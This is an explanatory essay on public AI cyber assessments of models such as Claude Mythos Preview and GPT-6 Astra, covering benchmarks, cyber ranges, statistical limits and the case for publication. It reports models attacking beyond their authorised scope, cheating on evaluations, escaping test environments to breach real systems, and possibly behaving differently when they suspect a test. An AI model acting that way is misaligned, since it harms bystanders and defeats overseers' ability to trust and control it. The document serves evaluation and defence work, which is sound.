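# What published AI cyber assessments tell rival governments

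## Cyber assessments of AI models and why they are published

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a large language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and withheld it from general release, largely because of its skill at finding flaws in software and turning them into working attacks. A limited group of organisations that maintain important software got access, for defensive work only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which runs to more than 240 pages, became public the same day. So did *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical post that describes the model's security skills at length. Anthropic had never before published a system card for a model it was not offering for general sale. It said it wanted to document the model and learn from it while developing successors and safeguards fit for general release.

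A published cyber assessment is any public document that reports how well an AI model performs offensive cyber tasks, whoever wrote it. An assessment written to show risk at home also informs foreign governments about a national capability. The questions are what those governments learn from it and whether anyone should try to prevent that. The disclosure is inadvertent only in the sense that the publisher did not aim to inform a rival, though it may well have foreseen doing so.

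The assessments are meant for the public, regulators and defenders (the people who run networks and must decide how urgently to secure them). Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own tests of Mythos Preview, and its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, ends with advice to organisations on security updates, access controls and logging. Developers also have their own reasons to publish, and some laws now require them to release part of this material.

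### Who publishes, and what they print

Developers publish system cards, which come out with a model and report its capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The cyber section of the Mythos Preview card is seven pages long. It covers Anthropic's monitoring for misuse, scores on two public benchmarks (standard sets of tasks that anyone can use to compare models), a test built on old flaws in the Firefox browser, and a short account of trials by outside partners, whom the section does not name. Developers also publish further results in research posts between cards.

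Government institutes can check those claims from outside the company. AISI is a directorate of the UK's science and technology department. It dates from 2023 and often gets access to models before launch, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). A typical AISI report gives success rates by difficulty, the number of attempts, the computing budget and a list of ways the test was easier than a real attack.

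The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) charts how often that model and others succeeded at building exploits, with 95% confidence intervals. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI has no permanent leader, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has since stopped publishing its research. Congress began asking why in August. The government has also renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,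 or CAISSI. The White House settled a framework for testing models' hacking ability that summer, but American developers don't have to take part, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*.

Independent evaluators include security companies, university groups and research organisations. The security company Irregular writes its own unpublished tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic use. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this OpenAI model of September 2026 had a success rate of 63% on Irregular's easy challenges and 39% on its hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved a challenge in the top "Elite" class. University groups build benchmarks that anyone can run. The research group Epoch AI compiled the public evidence on Mythos Preview's cyber abilities in June 2026, after sceptics had accused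 Anthropic of exaggerating. The evaluators' independence depends on access, and the Associated Press points out that the big developers can restrict an outside firm's access or stop using it.

### The tests, from least to most realistic

All three groups rely on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, not what it will do or what its maker permits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, describes the main methods in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). These methods differ a good deal in how closely they resemble a real attack.

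Question sets are the furthest from actual cyber operations. The model answers multiple-choice or open questions about security, and its score is the share it gets right. This measures knowledge, but may not measure it very well. The questions and answers can turn up in a model's training data (contamination), and once the leading models all score near the maximum, the scores no longer distinguish them (saturation).

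Capture-the-flag puzzles, or CTFs, come from hacking competitions. The model works in an isolated environment that contains a weakness, and it passes if it retrieves a hidden "flag". The score is the share of puzzles it solves, usually over several attempts. AISI grades its puzzles from technical non-expert up to expert, and no model completed an expert one before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved all 35 puzzles that Anthropic ran from a public set called Cybench, ten times out of ten, and Anthropic concluded that the set was no longer informative about leading models. Even a perfect score is limited evidence about real attacks, because the evaluator tells the model what to look for, which nobody does for a real attacker, and each puzzle tests a narrow skill on its own.

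Some tests use real software instead. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the software should forbid, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. Scores on these tests look alike but mean quite different things. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks, each of which gives the model a general description of a known flaw in an open-source project and asks it to reproduce the flaw. Success shows that someone can reach the flaw but, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, not that an attacker could do harm with it.

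ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tries to measure how far a model can get from a flaw to full control. It uses 41 flaws, all since repaired, in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. It divides the path to full control into 16 capabilities, and a program checks each one, so a model gets credit for partial progress and a reader can see where it stopped. ExploitGym covers 898 repaired flaws and counts a success only if the model got in through the flaw the evaluators intended. Mythos Preview succeeded 157 times by that definition, and 226 times if any way in counts. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees one without its definition could easily misjudge the model.

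Averages can also mislead. Anthropic's Firefox test consisted of 250 trials that started from 50 different categories of crash, and almost every success came from the same two flaws. Anthropic therefore ran a second version without those two. The most realistic exercise of this kind has no fixed task list. The model searches current software for zero-days, which are flaws the maker does not yet know about. The results are a count and some case histories, which can be very persuasive but are hard to compare across models. Cheng and colleagues wanted harder benchmarks for that reason.

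A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which a model can try a multi-step attack without harm. AISI's range "The Last Ones" represents a corporate network. It has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to finish it. AISI reports both the average number of steps a model completes and the number of attempts that reach the end. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps but finished only three times in ten. It also failed to complete "Cooling Tower", a range focused on industrial equipment. AISI did not conclude from this that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network.

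The Last Ones had weak defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, concerns a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run (unfinished runs are excluded), while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, according to The Jakarta Post, but it stopped being a challenge the first time it was used. The median run cost $168 for the newer of the two models, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), which also covers AISI's caveats. The network was small, no human defenders were watching it, one standard protection was off for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The result is good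 evidence that these models can find their own route through a better-secured network, but it leaves open whether they could do so against a competent security team.

Unlike these tests, an uplift trial has human participants. Researchers give some of them the model and others only ordinary resources, such as a search engine, and then compare how the two groups perform on the same task. The difference comes closest to answering the question most policymakers ask, which is how much more dangerous someone becomes with the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno argues that every dangerous-capability evaluation should address this question separately for novices, experts, organisations and states, since each starts with different skills and resources. Most cyber assessments do not address it. The Mythos Preview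 card has two uplift trials in its biology section and none in its cyber section, and AISI did not measure how much the models that solved Zero Energy would help a human attacker.

### Elicitation and safeguards

The same model can get very different scores on the same test depending on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, computing budget and training that evaluators use to draw out its best performance. Evaluators have no standard way of doing this, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that this makes results from different developers hard to compare. On the ExploitBench scoreboard, for example, only one model besides Mythos Preview reached the top level, full control. It did so on two of the 41 flaws, and only inside a proprietary scaffold, which is the software around a model that supplies its tools and organises its steps.

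Budget matters at least as much. Models read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and AISI capped each attempt on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still improving when it hit the cap. Evaluators therefore tend to present their results as lower bounds, meaning that the model can do at least this much under the test conditions and might do more for someone with more money or better tools. The bound applies only to the task tested, so a result on an undefended network doesn't show that the model can do as much on a defended one.

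Assessment results also depend on a model's safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests and add filters that monitor or block misuse. Safeguards-off testing disables the misuse filters to measure the model's underlying capability. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers often test before adding any safeguards, after adding them, and as close to release as possible. Anthropic keeps a "helpful only" version of its models without safeguards, but the Mythos Preview card reports results from the final, safeguarded version unless otherwise stated. AISI, by contrast, switched off the cyber safeguards for Zero Energy and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

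A score measured with safeguards off describes the capabilities available to the model's owner. Customers' access to those capabilities depends on the model's filters, for which developers publish separate numbers. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate does not measure how capable a model would be if it complied.

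### Thresholds and the decision to release

Developers run these tests partly because their own policies require them to make decisions based on the results. Each member company of the Frontier Model Forum has published a framework for severe risks. Most of these frameworks include capability thresholds, which describe in advance the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards or a restriction on release. The cyber thresholds mostly concern a model's ability to give substantial help to people with little expertise or to carry out a whole attack without human involvement.

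AI developers define their cyber thresholds differently. As of January 2026, Amazon's threshold concerned a "moderately skilled" person, someone with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive operations. Meta's first cyber threshold was an outcome, the automated compromise of a company-sized network that follows best security practice. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can, without human intervention, find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened real-world systems, or if it can devise and execute new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

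No test score converts directly into one of these levels. The Frontier Model Forum recommends weighing several evaluations together and concedes that developers must use their own judgement to interpret words such as "significant". It also notes that the frameworks generally do not discuss thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced attackers, which include state hacking units. The companies wrote their thresholds mostly with less skilled attackers in mind, so a rating of High or Critical does not estimate what a government could do with the model.

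An assessment can affect how a developer releases a model even before the evidence is complete. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote of Astra, which was then unreleased, that preliminary results were strong enough that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level. As a result, it released the model with stronger safeguards and a stricter limit on what accounts it considered higher-risk could ask for.

With Mythos Preview, by contrast, Anthropic assessed cyber risks outside its formal risk policy, in a separate section of the card. Under the policy, it weighed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models (ones that act against their developers' intentions) and automated research, and judged the catastrophic risk from them to be low. According to a footnote, the policy did not require Anthropic to hold the model back. The company did so because of its cyber findings, which it then published.

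## What a foreign analyst can and cannot learn from a published assessment

Open-source intelligence is intelligence drawn from publicly available material. Suppose an analyst in a foreign defence ministry gathers it from two documents published in April 2026, the Mythos Preview system card and AISI's evaluation of the same model, which anyone can download. The analyst reports to a defence planner, who has to decide which of the country's networks to protect first and how quickly. The planner may also command hackers and want to know how they compare with the model.

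The documents answer some of the planner's questions quite well, but for others they give a precise number that supports much weaker conclusions than it seems to.

### Skill

The most dependable information in a published assessment is the comparison between models. On CyberGym, the set of 1,507 known flaws, Anthropic gives Mythos Preview a score of 0.83, against 0.67 for its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. On The Last Ones, the 32-step corporate network, AISI found that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Mythos Preview 22. Most problems with these tests affect both models, so the gap between them is better evidence than either score. The size of the gap still depends partly on the evaluator's token limit, because AISI finds that recent models gain more than older ones from a large token budget.

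Anthropic's Firefox test shows that its models improved at turning flaws into working exploits, and it also shows the limits of that result. Opus 4.6 first managed this only twice in several hundred attempts. In the later, formal version of the test, Mythos Preview could exploit four flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit one, unreliably. But Anthropic ran the test on the browser's JavaScript engine without the process sandbox, the layer that confines a web page's code. Success there is an early stage of an attack through a browser and does not give the attacker control of the user's computer. OpenAI later reported that GPT-6 Astra had built a full chain, which escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the machine once the browser opened a file. An analyst can tell these two results apart by checking which protections the evaluator left out.

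A planner can act on this, most obviously by shortening the time ministries take to install security updates, since both CyberGym and the Firefox test concern flaws that already have fixes. The planner cannot look up which of the ministries' programs are at risk from newly found flaws, because Anthropic withheld the details of flaws that were still unpatched.

A reader of the card could also mistake one finding for two. In its paragraph on outside testing, Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview solved a simulated corporate network that would take an expert more than 10 hours, but did not solve an industrial range. Anthropic doesn't name the tester. Later that month, AISI published a very similar pair of results, with an estimate of 20 hours for the corporate network. These could be independent findings or the same finding reported twice, and a careful analyst would count them as one unless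 there was a reason to separate them.

### Reliability, and how little ten runs prove

A planner also needs to know how often an attack would work. In April, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development, finished in 6 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, although AISI's first report on it gave 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

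A short calculation shows how far the runs support the conclusion that Mythos Preview became twice as reliable in a month.

Suppose a model has a fixed chance p of finishing the range on each attempt, and that before the test the analyst considers every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely (a uniform prior). After s successes and f failures, the probability density at each value of p is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f. This is a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution, with a mean of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end leaves a 95% interval.

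Three successes and seven failures give Beta(4,8), with a mean of 33% and an interval from 10.9% to 61.0%. Six successes and four failures give Beta(7,5), with a mean of 58% and an interval from 30.8% to 83.3%. The table adds two more cases, one real and one invented.

| Result | Distribution | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, April: 3 of 10 | Beta(4,8) | 33% | 11% to 61% |
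| Later checkpoint, same range, May: 6 of 10 | Beta(7,5) | 58% | 31% to 83% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, December: 12 of 12 | Beta(13,1) | 93% | 75% to 99.8% |
| Invented case: 30 of 100 | Beta(31,71) | 30% | 22% to 40% |

The April and May intervals overlap from 31% to 61%. If one draws a value of p at random from each distribution, the May value is higher about 90% of the time. The analyst therefore has fair grounds for thinking that the model improved, but hardly any for saying by how much. It helps a little that the May checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the April checkpoint had never finished it.

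Comparisons between companies are shakier still. GPT-5.5 and the April version of Mythos Preview have identical results on The Last Ones, and AISI's two figures for GPT-5.5 differ by a single run. On AISI's expert puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview 68.6%. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that this gap is within the margin of error. In April, AISI had reported 73% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks. An analyst who used these numbers to report that OpenAI had overtaken Anthropic, or that Mythos Preview had got worse, would probably be reporting noise.

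How much the uncertainty matters depends on whether an attacker can try again. With a 30% chance of success per attempt, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. If the true chance per attempt is 11%, that falls to 44%, and if it is 61%, it rises to 99%. A planner could reasonably prepare for the worst of these. But the calculation assumes that failed attempts don't alert the defender. In AISI's range, the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, whereas on a live network the first attempt that triggered an alarm might well lead the defender to block any more.

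More runs would narrow the interval, as the invented case shows, but even a hundred would be evidence about only one simulated network, The Last Ones. The calculation also treats the runs as independent, which may be generous, since a model that misunderstands part of the network is likely to misunderstand it every time.

### Cost and time

Token budgets are the easiest item for an analyst to convert into money. AISI put the cost of a 100-million-token range attempt at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. An attempt of that size cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, both Chinese open-weight models. These models differ in skill, so a lower price per attempt does not necessarily mean a lower price per success. Even at the highest of these prices, though, a hundred attempts would cost about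 $8,500, a negligible sum for a defence ministry.

The planner learns from these prices that cost will not keep a state or a moderately funded criminal group from trying. The prices are less informative about what an operation costs, because they cover what a tester paid for tokens but leave out staff, preparation and the developer's spending on building the model.

Duration may be more useful than price. For the Zero Energy test of December 2026, Help Net Security reports median times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, whose median cost was also higher, at $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If a ministry's security staff go home on Friday and look at alerts on Monday, even the slower model would have time to finish. The comparison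 is rough because nobody was responding inside the test range, and a model trying to stay hidden might have to go more slowly. The planner can still compare these times with the ministry's own response times.

### Rate of progress

AISI measures progress with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability, here 80%. It measures length by estimating how long a human expert would need for each of its puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, which had also been AISI's estimate for cyber that November. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its cyber estimate to 4.7 months. It published the new estimate in May, adding that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded even the faster trend, and that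 it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend.

The revision makes a large difference to anyone who plans ahead. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes after a year if it doubled every eight months, and to about 94 if it doubled every 4.7 months. After three years, a fairly normal period for replacing a government network, the horizon at the faster rate would be about nine times as long as at the slower one. AISI warns that its curve describes past results and is neither a prediction nor a law.

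The estimate has other weak points, most of which AISI lists itself. Human experts timed only a little over a third of the tasks. Just six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes twelve, and few experts have timed any of them. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so AISI cannot say how long a task would have to be before the model began to fail, and the upper end of the model's horizon is close to guesswork.

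The general trend is more reliable, since leaving out any single model keeps the pre-Mythos doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI derives a similar figure, 4.2 months, from the software tasks of METR, a research non-profit. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead. A planner can therefore rely on capability doubling in months rather than years, but not on the second digit of the 4.7-month estimate.

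### Where the model fails

The list of failures goes out of date faster than any other part of an assessment. It also looks like the most valuable part, because it seems to show a defender which systems are safe. In the card, Anthropic treated Mythos Preview's April failure on the industrial range as a limit on how large the improvement was. The next month, AISI published tests in which a newer checkpoint of the same model finished AISI's industrial range. A planner who had put off protecting power stations because of the April failure would have lost that reason within weeks.

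Another failure in the card is more instructive because it depended on how well the sandbox (an isolated environment for running untrusted code) was maintained. When outside testers gave the model a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches, it found no new way out. It was very good at escaping sandboxes with known flaws or configuration mistakes. This supports ordinary maintenance as a defence, at least against this model, but less strongly against later ones, since both Astra models got through Zero Energy's hardened network.

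Engadget reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*, a Romanian account of the same results, adds that progress in 2026 exceeded AISI's forecasts even though AISI kept raising them during the year. AISI had the models, the transcripts and the people who designed the range, so a foreign analyst with only the published pages should expect to forecast less accurately.

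Some failures involve a model disobeying its instructions. On 28 September 2026 AISI published a test of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the results. In a simulation with its misuse filters off, Astra completed an out-of-scope supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, though AISI used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

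Those percentages do not establish a capability trend, because they do not show whether a low-scoring model was unable to carry out the attack or stayed within its instructions. The planner does learn that a very capable model may be awkward to use as a weapon. A government that wants a quiet operation against one ministry has little use for an agent that also attacks bystanders and so draws attention. AISI's main reservation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

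### Safeguards and access

Anthropic's monitors for Mythos Preview sort suspicious requests into three categories. The worst contains uses that are almost never innocent, such as developing computer worms. The middle category includes exploit development, which has some legitimate uses but could do serious harm. The mildest includes looking for vulnerabilities. Because only vetted partners had access, Anthropic monitored all three categories and blocked none automatically. For future general releases, it planned to block the worst category and, in many or most cases, exploit development.

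This gives the planner a rough idea of what people outside the partner group could get from Anthropic's next public model, which is considerably less than the test scores suggest. It doesn't show how well the blocking would hold against a determined intelligence service. The planner also can't learn much from the filters about the country where the developer is based, because a company can switch off its own filters, as AISI's tests demonstrate.

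The card mentions government organisations among the outside testers, in addition to the partners who use the model for defence. An analyst cannot conclude from this that American or British military hackers have the model, since the documents are equally consistent with wide military use and with none. A government body that tests a model for risk does not necessarily use it in attacks.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that its unreleased model Astra might reach the company's Critical level. It listed the security measures it was taking, including isolated test environments, encryption of the model's parameters and tighter limits on network access. A rival learns that OpenAI considers the model worth stealing, and that it paused some internal work on Astra because that work did not yet meet the new requirements. The list has too little detail to show how good the protection is.

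### The lag between testing and publication

Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February 2026 and published the card on 7 April, six weeks later. AISI's estimate of 4.7 months dates from February and became public in May. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, and AISI published its Zero Energy result on 1 December.

A published assessment can show an analyst that a capability existed by a certain date, but not how much earlier it appeared. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by a little over half in three months, so a three-month-old figure is noticeably out of date. AISI notes that later checkpoints of the same model can also change the estimate of what the best models can do, even without a new release. Developers are not obliged to tell foreign readers about these checkpoints.

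A single document can also report results from different versions of a model. Anthropic's own cyber results in the card come from the final version, while its outside testers had an early one, so the two sets of results together don't describe any one version.

### Errors that make a capability look larger

The test networks are the best-known source of exaggeration. AISI concluded from The Last Ones only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once someone had got it inside. Zero Energy was much harder, but it ran entirely on the simulated company's own machines, without the cloud services that most organisations now use to manage logins, and it had no real users. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports a warning from Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security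 Centre (NCSC), that the result does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. The test may therefore exaggerate what AI could do to a well-run defence ministry's network, but not to a small-town hospital's.

Contamination can make a model look more skilled than it is, especially on benchmarks made up of old, published flaws. *GPT-6 Astra*, from the company blog noze, reports that Astra scored 100% on one benchmark and 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. A company blog is not the best authority, and the new tasks may have been harder, but a drop that large is a good reason to give more weight to tests on unfamiliar targets.

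AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as reaching the goal by an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* puts the rate at 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs per model. ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026) gives 7.8% for Mythos Preview. AISI regards its rates as lower bounds because it may have missed some cases.

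These are rates of attempted cheating, so an analyst shouldn't simply subtract them from the scores. AISI's staff read the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to the best of their knowledge none of those results includes a success achieved by cheating. Other evaluators may check less thoroughly or have less time. AISI mentions that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. A foreign reader doesn't have the transcripts and has to rely on the evaluator's account.

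Evaluators also leave out runs that broke down for technical reasons. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut off a twelfth. Leaving out the twelfth run seems reasonable, but if AISI had counted it as a failure, the lower end of the 95% interval would have dropped from 74% to 64%.

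Finally, developers have commercial reasons to make their models look impressive. Customers and investors can infer that a model described as too dangerous to sell is also very good. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained of "fear-based marketing" around restricted releases, according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance*, citing Ars Technica. Altman runs a competitor to Anthropic, so he has a commercial motive too. AISI is a better check on Anthropic because it sells nothing, and it also found a marked improvement. It thought the improvement probably came from general progress in autonomy, reasoning and coding, and so was not specific to one model.

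The same companies also want to look safe, which affects other numbers. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* says OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in one test and that Astra never did. AISI's September test ranked the two models in the opposite order. Socket is a security vendor with its own reasons to emphasise supply-chain attacks, but the discrepancy is real and probably reflects two quite different tests. A planner who saw only the launch announcement would think Astra far more obedient than AISI found it to be.

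Even a difficulty label such as "medium" can mislead, because it need not mean the same thing for every attacker. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on medium challenges (15%) as on easy ones (14%), while Astra solved 30% of the medium ones, less than half its rate on the easy ones.

### Errors that make a capability look smaller

Saturation works in the opposite direction. Two models with perfect scores on Cybench look equal, and they might be years of human practice apart.

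Limited elicitation has a similar effect. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons, because without that cap recent models succeed too often for a horizon to be calculated. The cap makes models comparable over time but understates what all of them can do. In a separate study, AISI found that raising such caps changes both the measured capability and how fast the leading models appear to improve. A state with its own engineers would not be working under AISI's limits.

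Grading mistakes and test rules can both hide a model's successes. Anthropic corrected older Cybench results because its grader had marked some right answers as wrong. Evaluators also have to discard runs in which the model left the permitted area, but a real attacker has no such limit and could use some of the methods that count as cheating in a test. A planner would therefore be interested in both the strict and loose counts for Mythos Preview on ExploitGym, 157 and 226. The strict count is better for comparing models, and the loose one is closer to what an attacker would care about.

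Evaluators sometimes say that they are withholding information or underestimating a model's capabilities. AISI wrote of the Zero Energy results that the models' capabilities "likely exceed what we have shared". A foreign reader cannot tell how far the capabilities exceed the published results.

An analyst who read only test results would also miss the accidents of 2026, some of which involved live systems. In July, agents that had broken out of one of OpenAI's internal cyber evaluations breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained action against real people and organisations in an evaluation with open internet access and some filters off. These events show that models can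 sometimes get into systems that no evaluator built for them, which a range cannot show, but they are poor measurements because nobody controlled the conditions or counted the failures.

A test network without defenders exaggerates the threat to a well-guarded target, while a token cap understates what a rich attacker could achieve. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. An analyst is better off telling the planner which claims each error affects, and in which direction, than giving a single adjusted score.

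### From a score to a state's operational power

Even an analyst who knew exactly how often a given model could take over a given kind of network would not know what the country that owns the model could do with it. AISI says an attacker would have to turn the model's capability into initial access, and then avoid or outpace any security team that was watching. A state also needs targets, access, operators and intent.

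AISI supplied the target in Zero Energy. The model had to recover one administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that can serve as a credential, and the run ended when it did. A government has to work out for itself which network holds what it wants and what to do once inside. Stealing one document, watching a ministry for five years and switching off a port during a crisis all begin with a break-in, but they need different preparation, and a successful break-in is weak evidence of the ability to carry out the later steps.

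Access here means both a way into the target and access to the model itself. AISI's published ranges have largely given the model a way into the target at the start. A state may already have one through an agent, a supplier or an intrusion years earlier, but no AI evaluator would know about it. A private company owns Mythos Preview, and neither the card nor AISI's evaluation reports on what terms a military command could use it, with which filters, or on which classified networks.

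Whether a technical success is useful depends on the operators. Someone has to run the infrastructure, read the stolen material in its original language, keep agencies from interfering with each other's operations, and judge when to stop. A model might take over part of this work, but the published cyber ranges do not test how much. Skilled people may also gain the most from a strong model, in which case its release would widen the gap between experienced and new intelligence services.

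Tests reveal least about a government's intent. AISI's September result shows what Astra did when its instructions left it some discretion, but it is not evidence of what the British or US government would order. A planner who treats a rising score as a rising threat is adding a judgement about another government's intent, which the score does not measure.

Benchmark scores don't show whether a rival has access to the planner's networks. A rival with the best model in the world but no access would outscore one with last year's model and a supplier's password on every published benchmark. The planner should probably worry more about the second rival, and would have to learn about the password from another source.

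## The case for publishing the results

A foreign planner can get a fair comparison between models from a published assessment, but learns little about what a rival state could do with them. People who favour publishing think readers at home get much more from it. Anthropic has given its reasons for publishing in several posts. AISI has made no general case, but it publishes its results with advice. Some security researchers want to check the developers' claims, and some policy writers worry about everyone outside the small group with access to the best models.

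Supporters of publication want developers to release scores, methods and general findings, but hardly any of them want developers to publish everything. People who find software flaws usually follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the maker first and the public later, once a fix exists or a deadline has passed. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and the company withheld their details.

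### Warning defenders before similar models spread

The best-known argument goes like this:

1. Other developers will soon have models with similar cyber skills, and some attackers will get hold of them.
2. Defenders need time to repair software and change how they work, so a warning helps most if it comes before that happens.
3. Whoever tests the first such model can give the warning early.
4. Therefore they should publish what they found.

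In *Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 7 April, Anthropic said it expected cyber capabilities like its model's to spread before long, "potentially beyond actors who are committed to deploying them safely". Carlini and colleagues hoped that the technical details would show why they considered the model a watershed for security. They also advised defenders who would not get access to it to start looking for flaws with models already on sale and to install updates faster.

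The advice about updates follows from a test result. Mythos Preview could turn public information about flaws that already had fixes into working attacks, which used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. One attack on Linux took half a day and cost under $1,000, and a harder one took less than a day and cost under $2,000. Administrators can compare those times with how long their own organisations take to install a fix.

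The first premise has held up well. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said OpenAI was finishing a similar model for a limited release. By May, GPT-5.5 had matched the April version of Mythos Preview on AISI's corporate range. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that many other companies would catch up in 6 to 12 months.

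Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to use the time before then. It gave Mythos Preview to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use it to search their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June the project added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. In October Anthropic began moving the members into a larger programme with three tiers of access.

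The partners found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws (those rated high or critical). Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws of all kinds in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave no total for the partners' fixes, but in its own search of open-source software, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

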